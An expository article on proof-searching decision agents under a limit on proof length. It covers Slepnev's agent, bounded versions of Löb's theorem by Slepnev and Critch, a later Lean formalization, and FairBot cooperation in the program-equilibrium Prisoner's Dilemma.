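# Decision agents that search for proofs about themselves under a limit on proof length

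## What does a limit on proof length change for a proof-searching agent?

A proof-searching agent is a computer program that chooses an action by looking for mathematical proofs about what follows from each possible action. It has access to its own source code and to the source code of the world it acts in, so it faces no ordinary uncertainty and finds things out only by deduction. Decision theorists and logicians, many of them on the forum LessWrong, have used such agents since about 2010 as a simplified model of a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

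Most theorems about these agents assume a search through all proofs, however long, which no computer can finish. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) starts from the observation that the classical theorems about self-reference describe the behaviour of systems with unbounded resources, while real systems have limited memory and speed. A real agent must stop searching at some point, and the natural limit is a fixed proof length, counted in the symbols of the written-out proof. With this limit, parts of the theory need new arguments and some of its conclusions change.

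### The agent and its loop

Ordinary decision theory treats the payoff as a function of the action and picks the action with the highest payoff. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why an agent inside its own world has no such function. The world program, U(), takes no input. It calls the agent program, A(), and returns a number, the payoff. Since A() is a fixed program, it returns one fixed action, so U() returns one fixed payoff. Asking what U() would have returned if A() had returned a different action means asking about a computation that never happens.

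Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, offered a way round this in 2010, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. His agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "A()=a → U()=u", where a is an action and u a payoff, and takes the action with the best payoff it has proved. The arrow is the plain "if … then" of logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second false. In pseudocode, with Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, as the system in which the agent searches:

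```
def A():
    best_action = default
    best_payoff = none
    for each string s of at most L symbols:
        if s is a valid PA proof of "A()=a → U()=u"
           for some action a and payoff u:
            if best_payoff is none or u > best_payoff:
                best_action = a
                best_payoff = u
    return best_action
```

The agent uses the default when its search finds nothing. Slepnev's original didn't specify what to do in that case, and when a commenter asked, he suggested a random action or zero. The agent obtains its own source code by quining, a technique for writing a program that can reproduce its own code.

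Here is a world with two actions and no complications:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1: return 3
    else: return 7
```

A proof of "A()=2 → U()=7" needs only the code of U(). If A() returns 2, U() takes its second branch and returns 7, because 2 is not 1. The proof of "A()=1 → U()=3" is just as easy and doesn't use the code of A() either. If L is large enough for both proofs, the loop finds them and keeps 7 as the best payoff, so A() returns 2 and U() returns 7.

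A() returns 2, so "A()=1" is false, and an implication with a false first part is true whatever comes after the arrow. "A()=1 → U()=1000" is therefore true, and if the agent found a proof of it, 1000 would beat 7 and the agent would return 1. Slepnev argues by contradiction that nothing like this can happen. Suppose the agent found that proof and 1000 was the highest payoff on its list. The agent would return 1, making "A()=1" true, but U() would return 3, so PA would have proved a falsehood. As long as PA proves only truths, the agent really gets the best payoff on its list, because acting on the implication with that payoff makes its first part true.

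The guarantee covers only the winning entry. A commenter under the post pointed out that the argument gives no similar sense in which the losing entry, "A()=1 → U()=3", describes what would have happened if the agent had returned 1. The only support for that entry is that the search found a proof of it.

One reader in the same thread feared that two such agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would run each other's code forever. They do not, because the loop reads source code and checks strings without executing the other program. Another reader asked why the agent does not replace every call to A() in the world program with a constant, run the result for each constant and keep the best. Slepnev conceded that his search adds little when the calls are plainly visible. It helps when U() contains a second program that always returns the same action as A() but has different code. Substitution misses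 that program, but an agent that proves the two equal will take it into account.

The agents had a limit L on proof length from the start, and the unlimited agents of the theorems are a later idealisation. Slepnev's post has the agent look for proofs "up to a specified max length", and a slightly earlier post of his, *AI cooperation in practice*, describes programs that check all proofs up to size 3^^^^3, a number in Knuth's arrow notation that is far too large to write out in digits. In a later comment under *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai that Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov built on), Slepnev wrote that algorithms with time limits came first and that the unlimited version came mostly from a wish to get rid of an arbitrary constant.

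### Proofs about proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. It also has induction, the principle that if something holds for 0, and holds for n+1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. PA proves that 2+2=4 and, by induction, that 0+n=n for every n. A formal proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, so a program can check it.

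PA directly describes only numbers, but Gödel coding lets it describe texts too by turning them into numbers. For example, if the symbols 0, S ("the next number after") and = have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the string S0=S0 can be coded by using its symbols' codes as exponents of successive primes: 2²·3¹·5³·7²·11¹ = 808,500. Factoring 808,500 into primes gives the string back. Whole proofs and programs get code numbers in the same way, so "this number codes a valid proof of that sentence" and "A() returns 2" both become statements of arithmetic.

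It then matters whether a claim about provability is made inside PA or outside it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, distinguishes ⊢φ, our assertion from outside PA that a PA proof of φ exists, from □φ, a sentence of arithmetic stating that some number codes a proof of φ. PA can use □φ in its own proofs. For instance, ⊢ 2+2=4 is a fact about PA, while □(2+2=4) is a long formula about numbers. The two are linked in one direction: if ⊢φ, then ⊢□φ, because PA can verify any given proof.

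PA is sound if everything it proves is true. So if PA is sound and proves that a program returns 1, the program returns 1. Slepnev's argument about the imaginary payoff of 1000 relied on soundness while reasoning about the agent from outside. The agent itself cannot rely on soundness, because of two theorems.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). PA therefore cannot prove ¬□(0=1), which says "there is no proof of 0=1", although nearly every mathematician believes the sentence is true.

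Löb's theorem is the more general result that if ⊢(□φ → φ), then ⊢φ. That is, if PA proves "if φ is provable then φ", PA proves φ. For example, unless PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, it cannot prove that any PA proof of the conjecture would be correct, even though that claim seems harmless. Gödel's second theorem follows when φ is 0=1, as Levine notes, because "if 0=1 is provable then 0=1" amounts to saying that 0=1 is not provable.

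For programs that search for proofs about themselves, Löb's theorem settles questions that look undetermined. *AI cooperation in practice* opens with such a puzzle, given here without its length limit. A program P searches for a PA proof that P returns 1, and returns 1 as soon as it finds one. Two outcomes seem equally coherent. Either P finds a proof and returns 1, or no such proof exists and P runs forever. But P's code ensures that it returns 1 if a proof exists, and PA can verify this, so ⊢(□(P()=1) → P()=1). By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P()=1, so the proof exists and P finds it.

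### What changes at a fixed length

We write □_k φ for the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and ⊢_k φ for our claim, made from outside the proof system, that φ has such a proof.

A limit on proof length makes the search halt, since there are finitely many strings of at most L symbols and checking each takes finite time. Without L, the loop above would never reach its last line, because PA has infinitely many theorems and the agent could never rule out finding a better payoff later. An agent with no limit and no other help would have to act on the first suitable proof it found, and its choice could then depend on the order in which it searched the proofs.

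□_k φ is also decidable, unlike □φ. A program can confirm □φ by finding a proof, but if there is none, it searches forever. For □_k φ, it can check every string of at most k symbols and report if none is a proof. If PA is consistent, it proves no sentence of the form ¬□φ. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that even one sentence is unprovable would show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. PA does prove ¬□_k φ whenever it is true, if only by writing out the whole check.

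The check takes a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and k = 100, there are about 10^170 strings to go through, and every further symbol multiplies the number by 50. Yet a hundred symbols would hardly hold the source code of A(), let alone a proof about it. Commenters on *AI cooperation in practice* roughly guessed that the feasible limit is 50 for a home computer, 100 for a worldwide distributed effort, and 500 for a computer the size of the universe doing one operation per bit per Planck time. They seem to have been counting in bits, as Slepnev was when he guessed that the programs in his post would need a proof about 10,000 bits long and so would try 2^10000 candidates. If so, the universe-sized computer could go through about 3×10^150 strings, some 19 orders of magnitude fewer than the 10^170 needed for k = 100 with 50 symbols.

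However, finding a proof can take less computation than establishing that none exists within the limit. Someone who has a proof can show it, and checking it is quick. Heuristics can also speed up the search for one. Slepnev allowed for them in his programs, provided that a program falls back on the complete search when its heuristics fail. Against an opponent that always defects, there is no proof for a heuristic to find, and he observed that the program has to run the whole search.

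Under a limit on proof length, failing to find a proof no longer means that no proof exists. Of the changes the limit makes, this one affects decisions most. In the earlier world that pays 3 or 7, U() might reach the 7 through a calculation so long that the shortest proof of "A()=2 → U()=7" has more than L symbols. The agent then finds "A()=1 → U()=3", finds nothing better, and takes action 1. It has proved nothing false and receives the payoff it proved, but it misses the better action. One commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post doubted that anyone could build a world in which his algorithm fails to optimise, except one so complicated that the proofs get too long. That exception covers many worlds when the agent's proofs are limited in length.

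Proof length also depends on how things are written, while provability mostly does not. Another commenter on the post remarked that an agent with finite resources may be able to prove things about one world program that it cannot prove about another that computes the same payoffs. A reader of *AI cooperation in practice* imagined a formal language that spells the number 1 with 3^^^3 symbols, which makes every proof that a program returns 1 absurdly long. That language is contrived, but milder differences in proof length occur between any two ordinary proof systems. A theorem about □_k therefore has to be stated for a particular system and notation, or allow enough slack for the differences not to matter.

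### Agents with an oracle

The unlimited theory avoids all of this by assuming an oracle, an imaginary device that determines in one step whether PA proves a given sentence. No program can do this. A halting oracle, which determines whether any given program ever stops, is enough, because a program that searches all PA proofs for a proof of φ, and stops when it finds one, will stop exactly when PA proves φ.

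*From halting oracles to modal logic* writes out an agent of this kind. Its world pays 10 if A() returns a₁ and 5 otherwise. The agent asks the oracle whether PA proves "A()=a₁ → U()=10" and returns a₁ if the answer is yes. If not, it asks the same about a₂, and a₂ is also its default. Its behaviour fits in one line:

A()=a₁ ↔ □(A()=a₁ → U()=10)

In this world U()=10 holds exactly when A()=a₁ does, so A()=a₁ can replace U()=10 inside the box. That leaves "A()=a₁ → A()=a₁", which is a tautology and so provable. The right-hand side is therefore true, and the agent returns a₁. This method finds the agent's action without examining any individual proofs. The same post extends it to any finite number of actions and outcomes, and tentatively suggests that a program could work out the answer in every such case.

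With □_k in place of □, the calculation gets stuck. The right-hand side now holds only if k is at least the length of the shortest proof of the implication, which depends on the code of U(). If PA proves two sentences equivalent, it proves both or neither, but their shortest proofs can differ in length by any amount, so replacing one with the other inside □_k can change whether the boxed statement is true.

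A negative answer from the oracle is also more informative than a failed search, since it rules out proofs of every length. PA cannot prove what an oracle agent does by tracing its steps, because no computation produces the oracle's answers. A limited agent is an ordinary program that halts, so PA can prove which action it returns by tracing its steps, although that proof is enormously longer than L.

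### Four questions

Each difference between the limited agent and the oracle agent puts some part of the unlimited theory in doubt. The first question is whether Löb's theorem still holds, and at what proof lengths, because so many results about agents that reason about themselves or each other rest on it. Its proof repeatedly turns a proof of something into a proof that the proof exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists the rule that permits this, ⊢(□φ → □□φ), among Löb's three conditions on provability. When proofs may have any length, this step is always available. Under a limit, each restatement uses up symbols, and the argument can exceed the limit before it is complete. In 2010 Slepnev handled this for one specific proof, which he put on the LessWrong wiki (Cousin it's *AI cooperation in practice*), by using a fast-growing series of limits to keep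 the steps apart. Critch's paper later gave a general bounded theorem.

A length limit also affects what an agent can prove about a failed search. Slepnev told a commenter that his agent could hardly ever prove which action it would take, because it would have to prove that it would not find a proof of a higher payoff, which amounts to assuming that its own proof checker is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this obstacle decisive for an unlimited search. The obstacle is weaker for a limited search, because PA proves, for each particular number n, that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. It is unclear how long such proofs are, and whether an agent can ever have one much shorter than a transcript of the failed search.

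Spurious proofs are a third worry. PA can prove what a halting agent does, so if the agent does not take action a, PA can prove that, and therefore also "A()=a → U()=u" for any u. Oracle agents guard against this with the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it will not take. The loop given earlier has some protection because it takes the maximum over all the proofs it finds, but other designs lack this. Demski and Garrabrant's agent for the five-and-ten problem, a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, takes the five if it searches long enough. Does a length limit keep such proofs out, or does it let them back in?

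Last, two parties can have different limits. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of what the agent will choose. If both have oracles, neither can out-compute the other, but with limits, one of them usually can. *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, in a passage from January 2011, describes a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which one agent has 10^100 computation steps and the other has 3^^^3, so the second can simulate the first when deciding what to do. It is far from obvious whether the extra computing power helps the agent that has it.

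## Does Löb's theorem survive a limit on proof length?

Critch was not sure that his bounded theorem was true until he had a proof, and his blog series about a program called IndignationBot explains why. IndignationBot defects against you exactly when it finds a proof that you will defect if it cooperates. With an unlimited search, Löb's theorem makes it defect even against a program that always cooperates. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Critch asks whether this strange behaviour arises only because the imagined agent has infinite resources. Only an infinite set can have a proper subset of its own size, and a picture with finitely many pixels cannot contain a complete copy of itself, as a fractal can. Perhaps Löb's theorem likewise applies only to agents with infinite resources.

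The logic gives a more definite reason for doubt. Suppose we limit the proof search of the program P, which returns 1 as soon as it finds a proof that it returns 1. The limited program P_k checks every string of at most k symbols, returns 1 if one of them proves "P_k()=1", and otherwise returns 0. Löb's theorem needs ⊢(□p → p), where p is the sentence "P_k()=1". But the code of P_k guarantees only □_k p → p, where □_k p means that p has a proof of at most k symbols, because a longer proof would not make P_k return 1. Critch makes the same point about a FairBot that searches proofs of length up to 10^100. One can prove that a proof of its cooperation within that limit would make it cooperate, but Löb's theorem requires the same for a proof of any length.

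Several people had told Critch that they expected the strange behaviour to survive a limit on proof length. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he recalls that he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and that people sometimes don't write up a claim because it is false. The claim turned out to be true, but Löb's theorem needs a different form under such a limit.

### Why a single limit is not enough

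The simplest change, replacing □ with □_k, makes Löb's theorem false for every k. The modified theorem would be that if ⊢(□_k φ → φ), then ⊢φ, but PA proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If φ has no such proof, PA proves ¬□_k φ by checking every string of at most k symbols, and the implication again follows. In particular, PA proves □_k(0=1) → 0=1, so the modified theorem would imply that PA proves 0=1.

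Every sentence satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem when the box has a fixed limit, although the hypothesis is hard to satisfy when the box has no limit. Yet P_k seems to differ from 0=1. We can show that □_k p → p holds for P_k by reading a few lines of code, and this argument is equally short whether k is a thousand or a googol. The argument just given for 0=1 checks every string of at most k symbols, so it gets longer as k grows. A bounded theorem therefore has to require that the implication has a proof that is short compared with the limit inside the box.

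There are two ways to do this. In 2012, Slepnev stated a maximum length for the proof of the implication. Critch instead lets k vary and asks for one proof that covers all k. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing k into it, which takes about as many symbols as k has digits.

### Slepnev's version

Slepnev's 2010 proof about cooperating programs needed a series of limits. Two years later he offered tentative proofs of general bounded theorems, using a shorter argument. Let T be PA or any stronger theory whose axioms a program can list. His bounded Löb theorem states that there is a computable function F such that T proves φ whenever T proves, in at most n symbols, "if φ has a T proof of at most F(n) symbols, then φ".

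Slepnev derived it from a bounded form of Gödel's second theorem, which states that if T proves in n symbols that no T proof of at most F(n) symbols ends in a contradiction, then T is inconsistent. To show this, he used a program R that searches T proofs up to a length G(n), somewhat larger than n, for a proof about R's own output. If R finds one, it makes the proved sentence false. It halts without printing if the proof shows that it prints something, and it prints something if the proof shows that it prints nothing.

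T can prove that R prints nothing. If R found a proof, there would also be a transcript of R's run, of length roughly exponential in G(n), showing that R did the opposite of what was proved. The proof and the transcript together would give a contradiction in fewer than F(n) symbols, since Slepnev chose F to grow much faster than that exponential. But T has already proved that there is no such contradiction, so R finds nothing and prints nothing. This argument takes only slightly more than n symbols, which is within R's search limit. R therefore finds a proof that it prints nothing, and then prints something, so T is inconsistent.

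Löb's theorem follows by adding ¬φ to T. The enlarged theory is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ. The hypothesis gives the enlarged theory a short proof that it has no proof of a contradiction in at most F(n) symbols. By the bounded Gödel theorem, the enlarged theory is then inconsistent, so T proves φ. Slepnev estimated that the resulting proof of φ has about G(n) symbols.

T can name F(n) in a short formula, using only the definition of F and the digits of n, just as "2^(2^100)" names a huge number in a few symbols. One reader objected that n symbols are too few to write down a number as large as F(n), which is true if the number has to be written out in digits.

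Size causes a more serious difficulty when the sentence is about an agent with a limit. *Part 4* explains that the LessWrong posts and the logician Pavel Pudlák's work on bounded consistency statements did not quite apply, because the agents' definitions refer to the lengths of proofs about those same agents. For example, the source code of the program P_k contains k, so a proof about P_k that writes k in binary has more than lg k symbols, where lg k is the number of binary digits of k. When n is above lg k, 2^n is already above k, and F(n) is much larger still. Slepnev's theorem would then need the implication with a limit far above k, but P_k supplies it only for k. This problem can be avoided when the limit has a very short name, but most numbers have no name much shorter than their digits.

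A follow-up on LessWrong went through the Gödel half again, counting symbols line by line. It replaced the exponential transcript with the number of symbols needed to check a given proof inside T, which its author guessed to be at most quadratic. That would bring F(n) down to something like n², which is tiny compared with k when n is a multiple of lg k. The follow-up left several things unproved, including two that a bounded Löb theorem for agents needs: that a suitable bound on the number of symbols exists and T can prove it, and that self-referring formulas with an extra variable can be used.

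### Critch's theorem

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system S, such as PA, with enough arithmetic to represent computable functions. It replaces the single sentence in Löb's theorem with a formula p(k) that has one free variable, such as "P_k()=1", and uses a computable function f to set the limit on proof length for each k.

The cost of checking enters through the proof expansion function E. If φ has a proof of n symbols, S can also prove □_n φ, and E(n) is an upper limit on the length of that second proof:

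if ⊢_n φ, then ⊢_{E(n)} □_n φ.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, the theorem then runs as follows. Suppose f(k) grows faster than E(O(lg k)), which means that for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c·lg k). Then there is a number k̂ such that

if ⊢ ∀k (□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)), then ⊢ ∀k > k̂, p(k).

The hypothesis is no longer trivial. S proves □_k(0=1) → 0=1 for each k, but the proof changes with k. A single proof for all k would prove that S is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

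For P_k, f(k) is k. S can verify from the code, with one proof that covers every k, that P_k returns 1 if "P_k()=1" has a proof of at most k symbols. By the theorem, S proves P_k()=1 for all k above k̂. If S is sound, P_k does return 1 for those k, and it can only do so by finding a proof within its limit. For very small k it returns 0, since k symbols are too few to write the sentence "P_k()=1". The same reasoning shows that FairBot_k cooperates with itself when k is large.

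The condition on f has to exclude limits that grow too slowly. A proof contains the sentence it proves, so if p(k) mentions k in binary, no proof of p(k) has fewer than lg k symbols. If f(k) were half of lg k, S could prove that □_{f(k)} p(k) is false for every k, and the hypothesis would hold for any p, even an absurd one.

### The proof and its lengths

The usual proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

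ψ ↔ (□ψ → p)

The sentence ψ is equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then p". Gödel's diagonal lemma supplies such sentences, much as quining supplies programs that contain their own code. Suppose ψ is provable. Then □ψ → p is provable, and so is □ψ, because S can check the proof of ψ. Together these give a proof of p. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □p. Combining this with the hypothesis □p → p gives □ψ → p, which is equivalent to ψ, so S proves ψ. S then also proves □ψ, and from □ψ → p it obtains p.

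The bounded proof follows the same route and gives every box a limit. It starts from the parametric diagonal lemma, which yields a formula ψ(k) with a free variable in place of a single sentence:

ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)), for all k.

We can choose the function g. When ψ(k) appears inside a box, k stands for a specific number written out in digits. So for each k, ψ(k) amounts to "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

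Four operations on proofs have a cost:

- **Bounded necessitation** turns a proof of n symbols into a proof, of at most E(n) symbols, that the first proof exists.
- The inner form of necessitation is the same fact proved within S: □_n φ → □_{E(n)} □_n φ.
- Implication distribution joins a proof of φ → χ, with a symbols, to a proof of φ, with b symbols. The result is a proof of χ with a + b symbols plus those needed to write out χ.
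- Quantifier distribution takes a proof of "for all k, φ(k)" with N symbols and makes a proof of φ(k) for one particular k. It copies the old proof and adds a line with the digits of k filled in, so the new proof has N symbols plus a multiple of lg k.

The table follows the argument line by line. Its third column gives the length of the proofs that each line refers to, where h(k) is E(g(k)). The last column gives an example with the linear checking function E(n) = e·n, the limit f(k) = k, and g(k) = √k, rounded down. Here c is a constant large enough for every line, and N is the length of the finished proof of line 8.

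| Line | What S proves | Proof length inside the box | With E(n) = e·n, f(k) = k, g(k) = √k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) | g(k) | √k |
| 2 | The sentence "ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))" has a short proof | c·lg k | c·lg k |
| 3 | If □_{g(k)} ψ(k), then "□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)" has a proof | g(k) + c·lg k | √k + c·lg k |
| 4 | If □_{g(k)} ψ(k), then "□_{g(k)} ψ(k)" has a proof | h(k) | e√k |
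| 5 | If □_{g(k)} ψ(k), then p(k) has a proof | g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k | (1+e)√k + c·lg k |
| 6 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k), for k > k₁ | f(k) | k |
| 7 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k), for k > k₁ | g(k) | √k |
| 8 | ψ(k), for k > k₁ | no box | no box |
| 9 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k), for k > k̂ | N + c·lg k, at most g(k) | N + c·lg k, at most √k |
| 10 | p(k), for k > k̂ | no box | no box |

Line 2 follows from line 1. The proof of line 1 covers all k and has a fixed length, so the proof of a particular instance is only a multiple of lg k in length. Implication distribution gives line 3, the inner form of necessitation gives line 4, and combining lines 3 and 4 gives line 5.

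The agent's limit matters at line 6. A proof of p(k) exists, and S has to show that it is no longer than f(k). In the concrete case, (1+e)√k + c·lg k is less than k for every k above some number k₁. Line 7 then follows from line 6 by the theorem's hypothesis. By line 1, line 7 is equivalent to ψ(k), so line 8 follows.

The rest of the argument requires a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols. Line 8 provides a single proof of N symbols that covers all k > k₁, and specializing it to a particular k gives a proof of N + c·lg k symbols. Since √k grows faster than lg k, this length stays within g(k) from some k̂ onward. Lines 7 and 9 together give p(k).

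So g(k) must be large enough for the instance of line 8 to fit, or the argument stops at line 9, and small enough that checking a proof of that length requires no more than f(k), or the argument stops at line 6. The growth condition on f ensures that some g meets both conditions. A linear E leaves a wide choice of g. If E(n) grew like n^16, √k would be far too large, because E(√k) would be about k^8, but g(k) = (lg k)² would still work, since (lg k)^32 eventually falls below k.

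N covers everything used to reach line 8, including the proof of the hypothesis. A program that is harder to analyse therefore has a higher threshold, even if its code uses the limit in the same way.

The argument restates a proof only at the levels shown in the table, and the self-referring formula ψ(k) makes further levels unnecessary. P_k therefore does not have to prove that P_k proves that P_k proves, and so on forever, which no proof of k symbols could contain.

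### Length comparisons inside the system

Lines 6 and 9 are theorems of S, so S has to prove that g(k) + h(k) + c·lg k is smaller than f(k) for large k. It is not enough for the inequality to be true.

The first step of an open problem listed by Levine is to establish "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem" for a specific proof system and coding, and then use the "repaired" argument for cooperation. "Internal domination" most naturally means that it must be provable in S, not merely true, that one function dominates another.

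An artificial limit shows that the theorem fails without this condition. Let S be PA, and suppose PA is consistent. Let f(k) be k if no number up to k codes a PA proof of 0=1, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f. Since PA is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k, so f does in fact grow fast enough. Let p(k) be the sentence "no number up to k codes a PA proof of 0=1".

PA proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k at once. If no number up to k codes a contradiction, p(k) is true and the implication holds. If some number does, f(k) is 0, and nothing has a proof of zero symbols, so □_{f(k)} p(k) is false and the implication still holds. The theorem's hypothesis is therefore satisfied, and PA would prove p(k) for all k above some k̂. PA would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

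The argument fails at line 6 because PA cannot prove that f(k) ever becomes large and stays large. Proving that would already rule out a contradiction. Ordinary choices of f don't have this problem. PA easily proves that k outgrows any multiple of √k or lg k, so an agent whose limit is k meets the requirement on f. Line 4 also uses E, the work needed for checking, inside S, so anyone who applies the theorem needs a bound on E that S can prove.

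### Non-standard numbers

A different objection to the theorem concerns the meaning of "there is a number k̂". Stevens (2016) raised it in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* on 24 July 2016, against version 4 of Critch's paper. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary natural numbers, but they are also true in non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus elements that behave like numbers but are larger than every ordinary one. Reasoning within PA cannot exclude these models.

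In a non-standard model, something may count as a proof even though nobody could write it down. Stevens's example is a chain of statements a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, where a₀ is an axiom and each later statement has a proof from the one before. The chain up to a₂ is an ordinary proof. A non-standard model also contains a "proof" that runs up to a_K for a non-standard K, which is infinitely long when viewed from outside the model. Stevens worried that k̂ might be non-standard too. FairBot_k would then cooperate with itself only for limits that no real program can have, and the theorem would be useless in practice.

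The form of the theorem resolves this. "There is a k̂" stands outside the turnstile ⊢, both in version 4 as Stevens quotes it and in version 5, which Critch submitted a month later, so it is our own claim about ordinary numbers. S proves the sentence "for all k > k̂, p(k)", which contains the digits of k̂, and a non-standard number has no digits that anyone could write. Stevens reinterprets the whole line, including the turnstile, inside a non-standard model, but an agent searches actual strings. For an ordinary k, a proof of at most k symbols has an ordinary code number below a known bound, so non-standard elements cannot add any proofs to the search.

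His worry would be justified if the theorem said only that PA proves some threshold exists. Let q(k) be the sentence "if any PA proof of 0=1 exists, the smallest code of one is below k". PA proves that there is some m such that q(k) holds for all k > m. If there is no proof of 0=1, any m will do, and if there is one, m can be the smallest code of such a proof. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove q(k) for any particular k. For example, PA can check that no number below 1,000 codes a proof of 0=1, so a proof of q(1000) would let PA prove its own consistency. An agent that searched for proofs of q(k) would therefore find nothing at any limit, even though PA proves that q(k) holds from some point on. Critch's theorem gives more than this, because its proof fixes k̂ by comparing the growth of ordinary functions before stating what PA proves.

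Stevens also measures proofs in lines, whereas Critch counts characters. A line can be any length, so infinitely many strings have at most k lines, and an agent could not finish checking them all.

The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), appeared three years later. In the abstract, Critch presents the result as one about proof systems with bounded resources, such as theorem provers and formal verification software.

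### A version for one concrete system

Critch's theorem holds for any proof system that meets certain conditions on efficiency. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settle whether one particular system meets them. The system is PA with two extra constants, for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of these is 0 and the other is 1. A proof is a tree of steps, and its length is the total number of symbols in all the steps.

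Their bounded Löb theorem fixes f(k) = k. Suppose that, for some number k₁,

⊢ ∀k > k₁ (□_k φ(k) → φ(k)).

Then there is a number k₂ such that ⊢_k φ(k) for every k > k₂.

This theorem's conclusion is more convenient for agents than Critch's. Critch's theorem gives one proof that φ(k) holds for all large k, and one still has to add that its instances fit within k symbols. This theorem directly gives, for each ordinary k above k₂, a proof of φ(k) that an agent with limit k will find. The threshold and the proofs are both outside the formal system, so Stevens's objection does not apply. Setting f(k) = k also rules out the artificial limit that made the general statement fail.

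Duclaux and colleagues list four assumptions behind Critch's 2019 proof. The system must be able to express every computable function, which theirs can because it extends PA. It must also write the number k in O(lg k) symbols, which theirs does by using binary numerals. Critch also assumes a mechanism for abbreviations, which they do not need. Finally, the system must be able to check a proof of n symbols by a proof whose length is linear in n, which means that the function E used above is linear.

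They proved that a polynomial of degree 16 bounds E for their system, but not that E is linear. This bound is enough because the only proofs restated in the argument have lengths that are powers of lg k, and the sixteenth power of such a length is still below k when k is large enough. So the theorem does not depend on an especially efficient proof system, although the threshold may depend on how efficient the system is.

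Line 4 requires that the bound also be provable within the system. Duclaux and colleagues show this using non-standard models. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They show that the inner form of necessitation, with its polynomial bound, is true in every model of their system, for all k at once, and conclude that the system proves it. The LessWrong follow-up had assumed this bound on how much work it takes to check a proof.

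They also checked the whole argument in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Their code first derives the bounded Löb theorem on the assumption that inner necessitation holds with a suitable bound. This takes about 23,000 lines, including the definitions of the system and its programs. Proving the assumption, a step that textbook accounts of provability usually state in one line, takes another 96,000 lines, out of about 159,000 for the project. Language models wrote most of the code, but Lean checks every step, and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

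## What do two bounded agents do when each reasons about the other?

Critch developed the bounded Löb theorem mainly for a game between two programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing the other's choice. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player: C | Other player: D |
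|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises your payoff by 1 and lowers theirs by 2. If the game is played only once, standard game theory therefore predicts that both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

The prediction can fail when the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this version in 2004, using a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one designer submits a different program, the remaining copy defects, and the new program gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium because neither designer gains by changing programs. But adding a comment to just one program's code makes both defect.

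FairBot_k looks at what the opponent does and ignores how its code is written:

```
def FairBot_k(opponent):
    for each string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a valid proof of "opponent(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

Here opponent(FairBot_k) is the action that the opponent returns after reading FairBot_k's code. Later papers call FairBot_k DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot, which always returns C, if k is large enough to allow the short proof that CooperateBot returns C.

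### FairBot_k against itself

Suppose both players are FairBot_k, with k = 10^100. Each returns C only after finding a proof that the other returns C. A proof of cooperation would seem to need a proof that the opponent finds a proof that its opponent finds a proof, and so on, which would never fit into k symbols. If so, both searches would run out and both programs would defect.

Critch writes that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists face this question, and that all of them got it wrong at first, as did he. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) later described putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the search to end without finding a proof.

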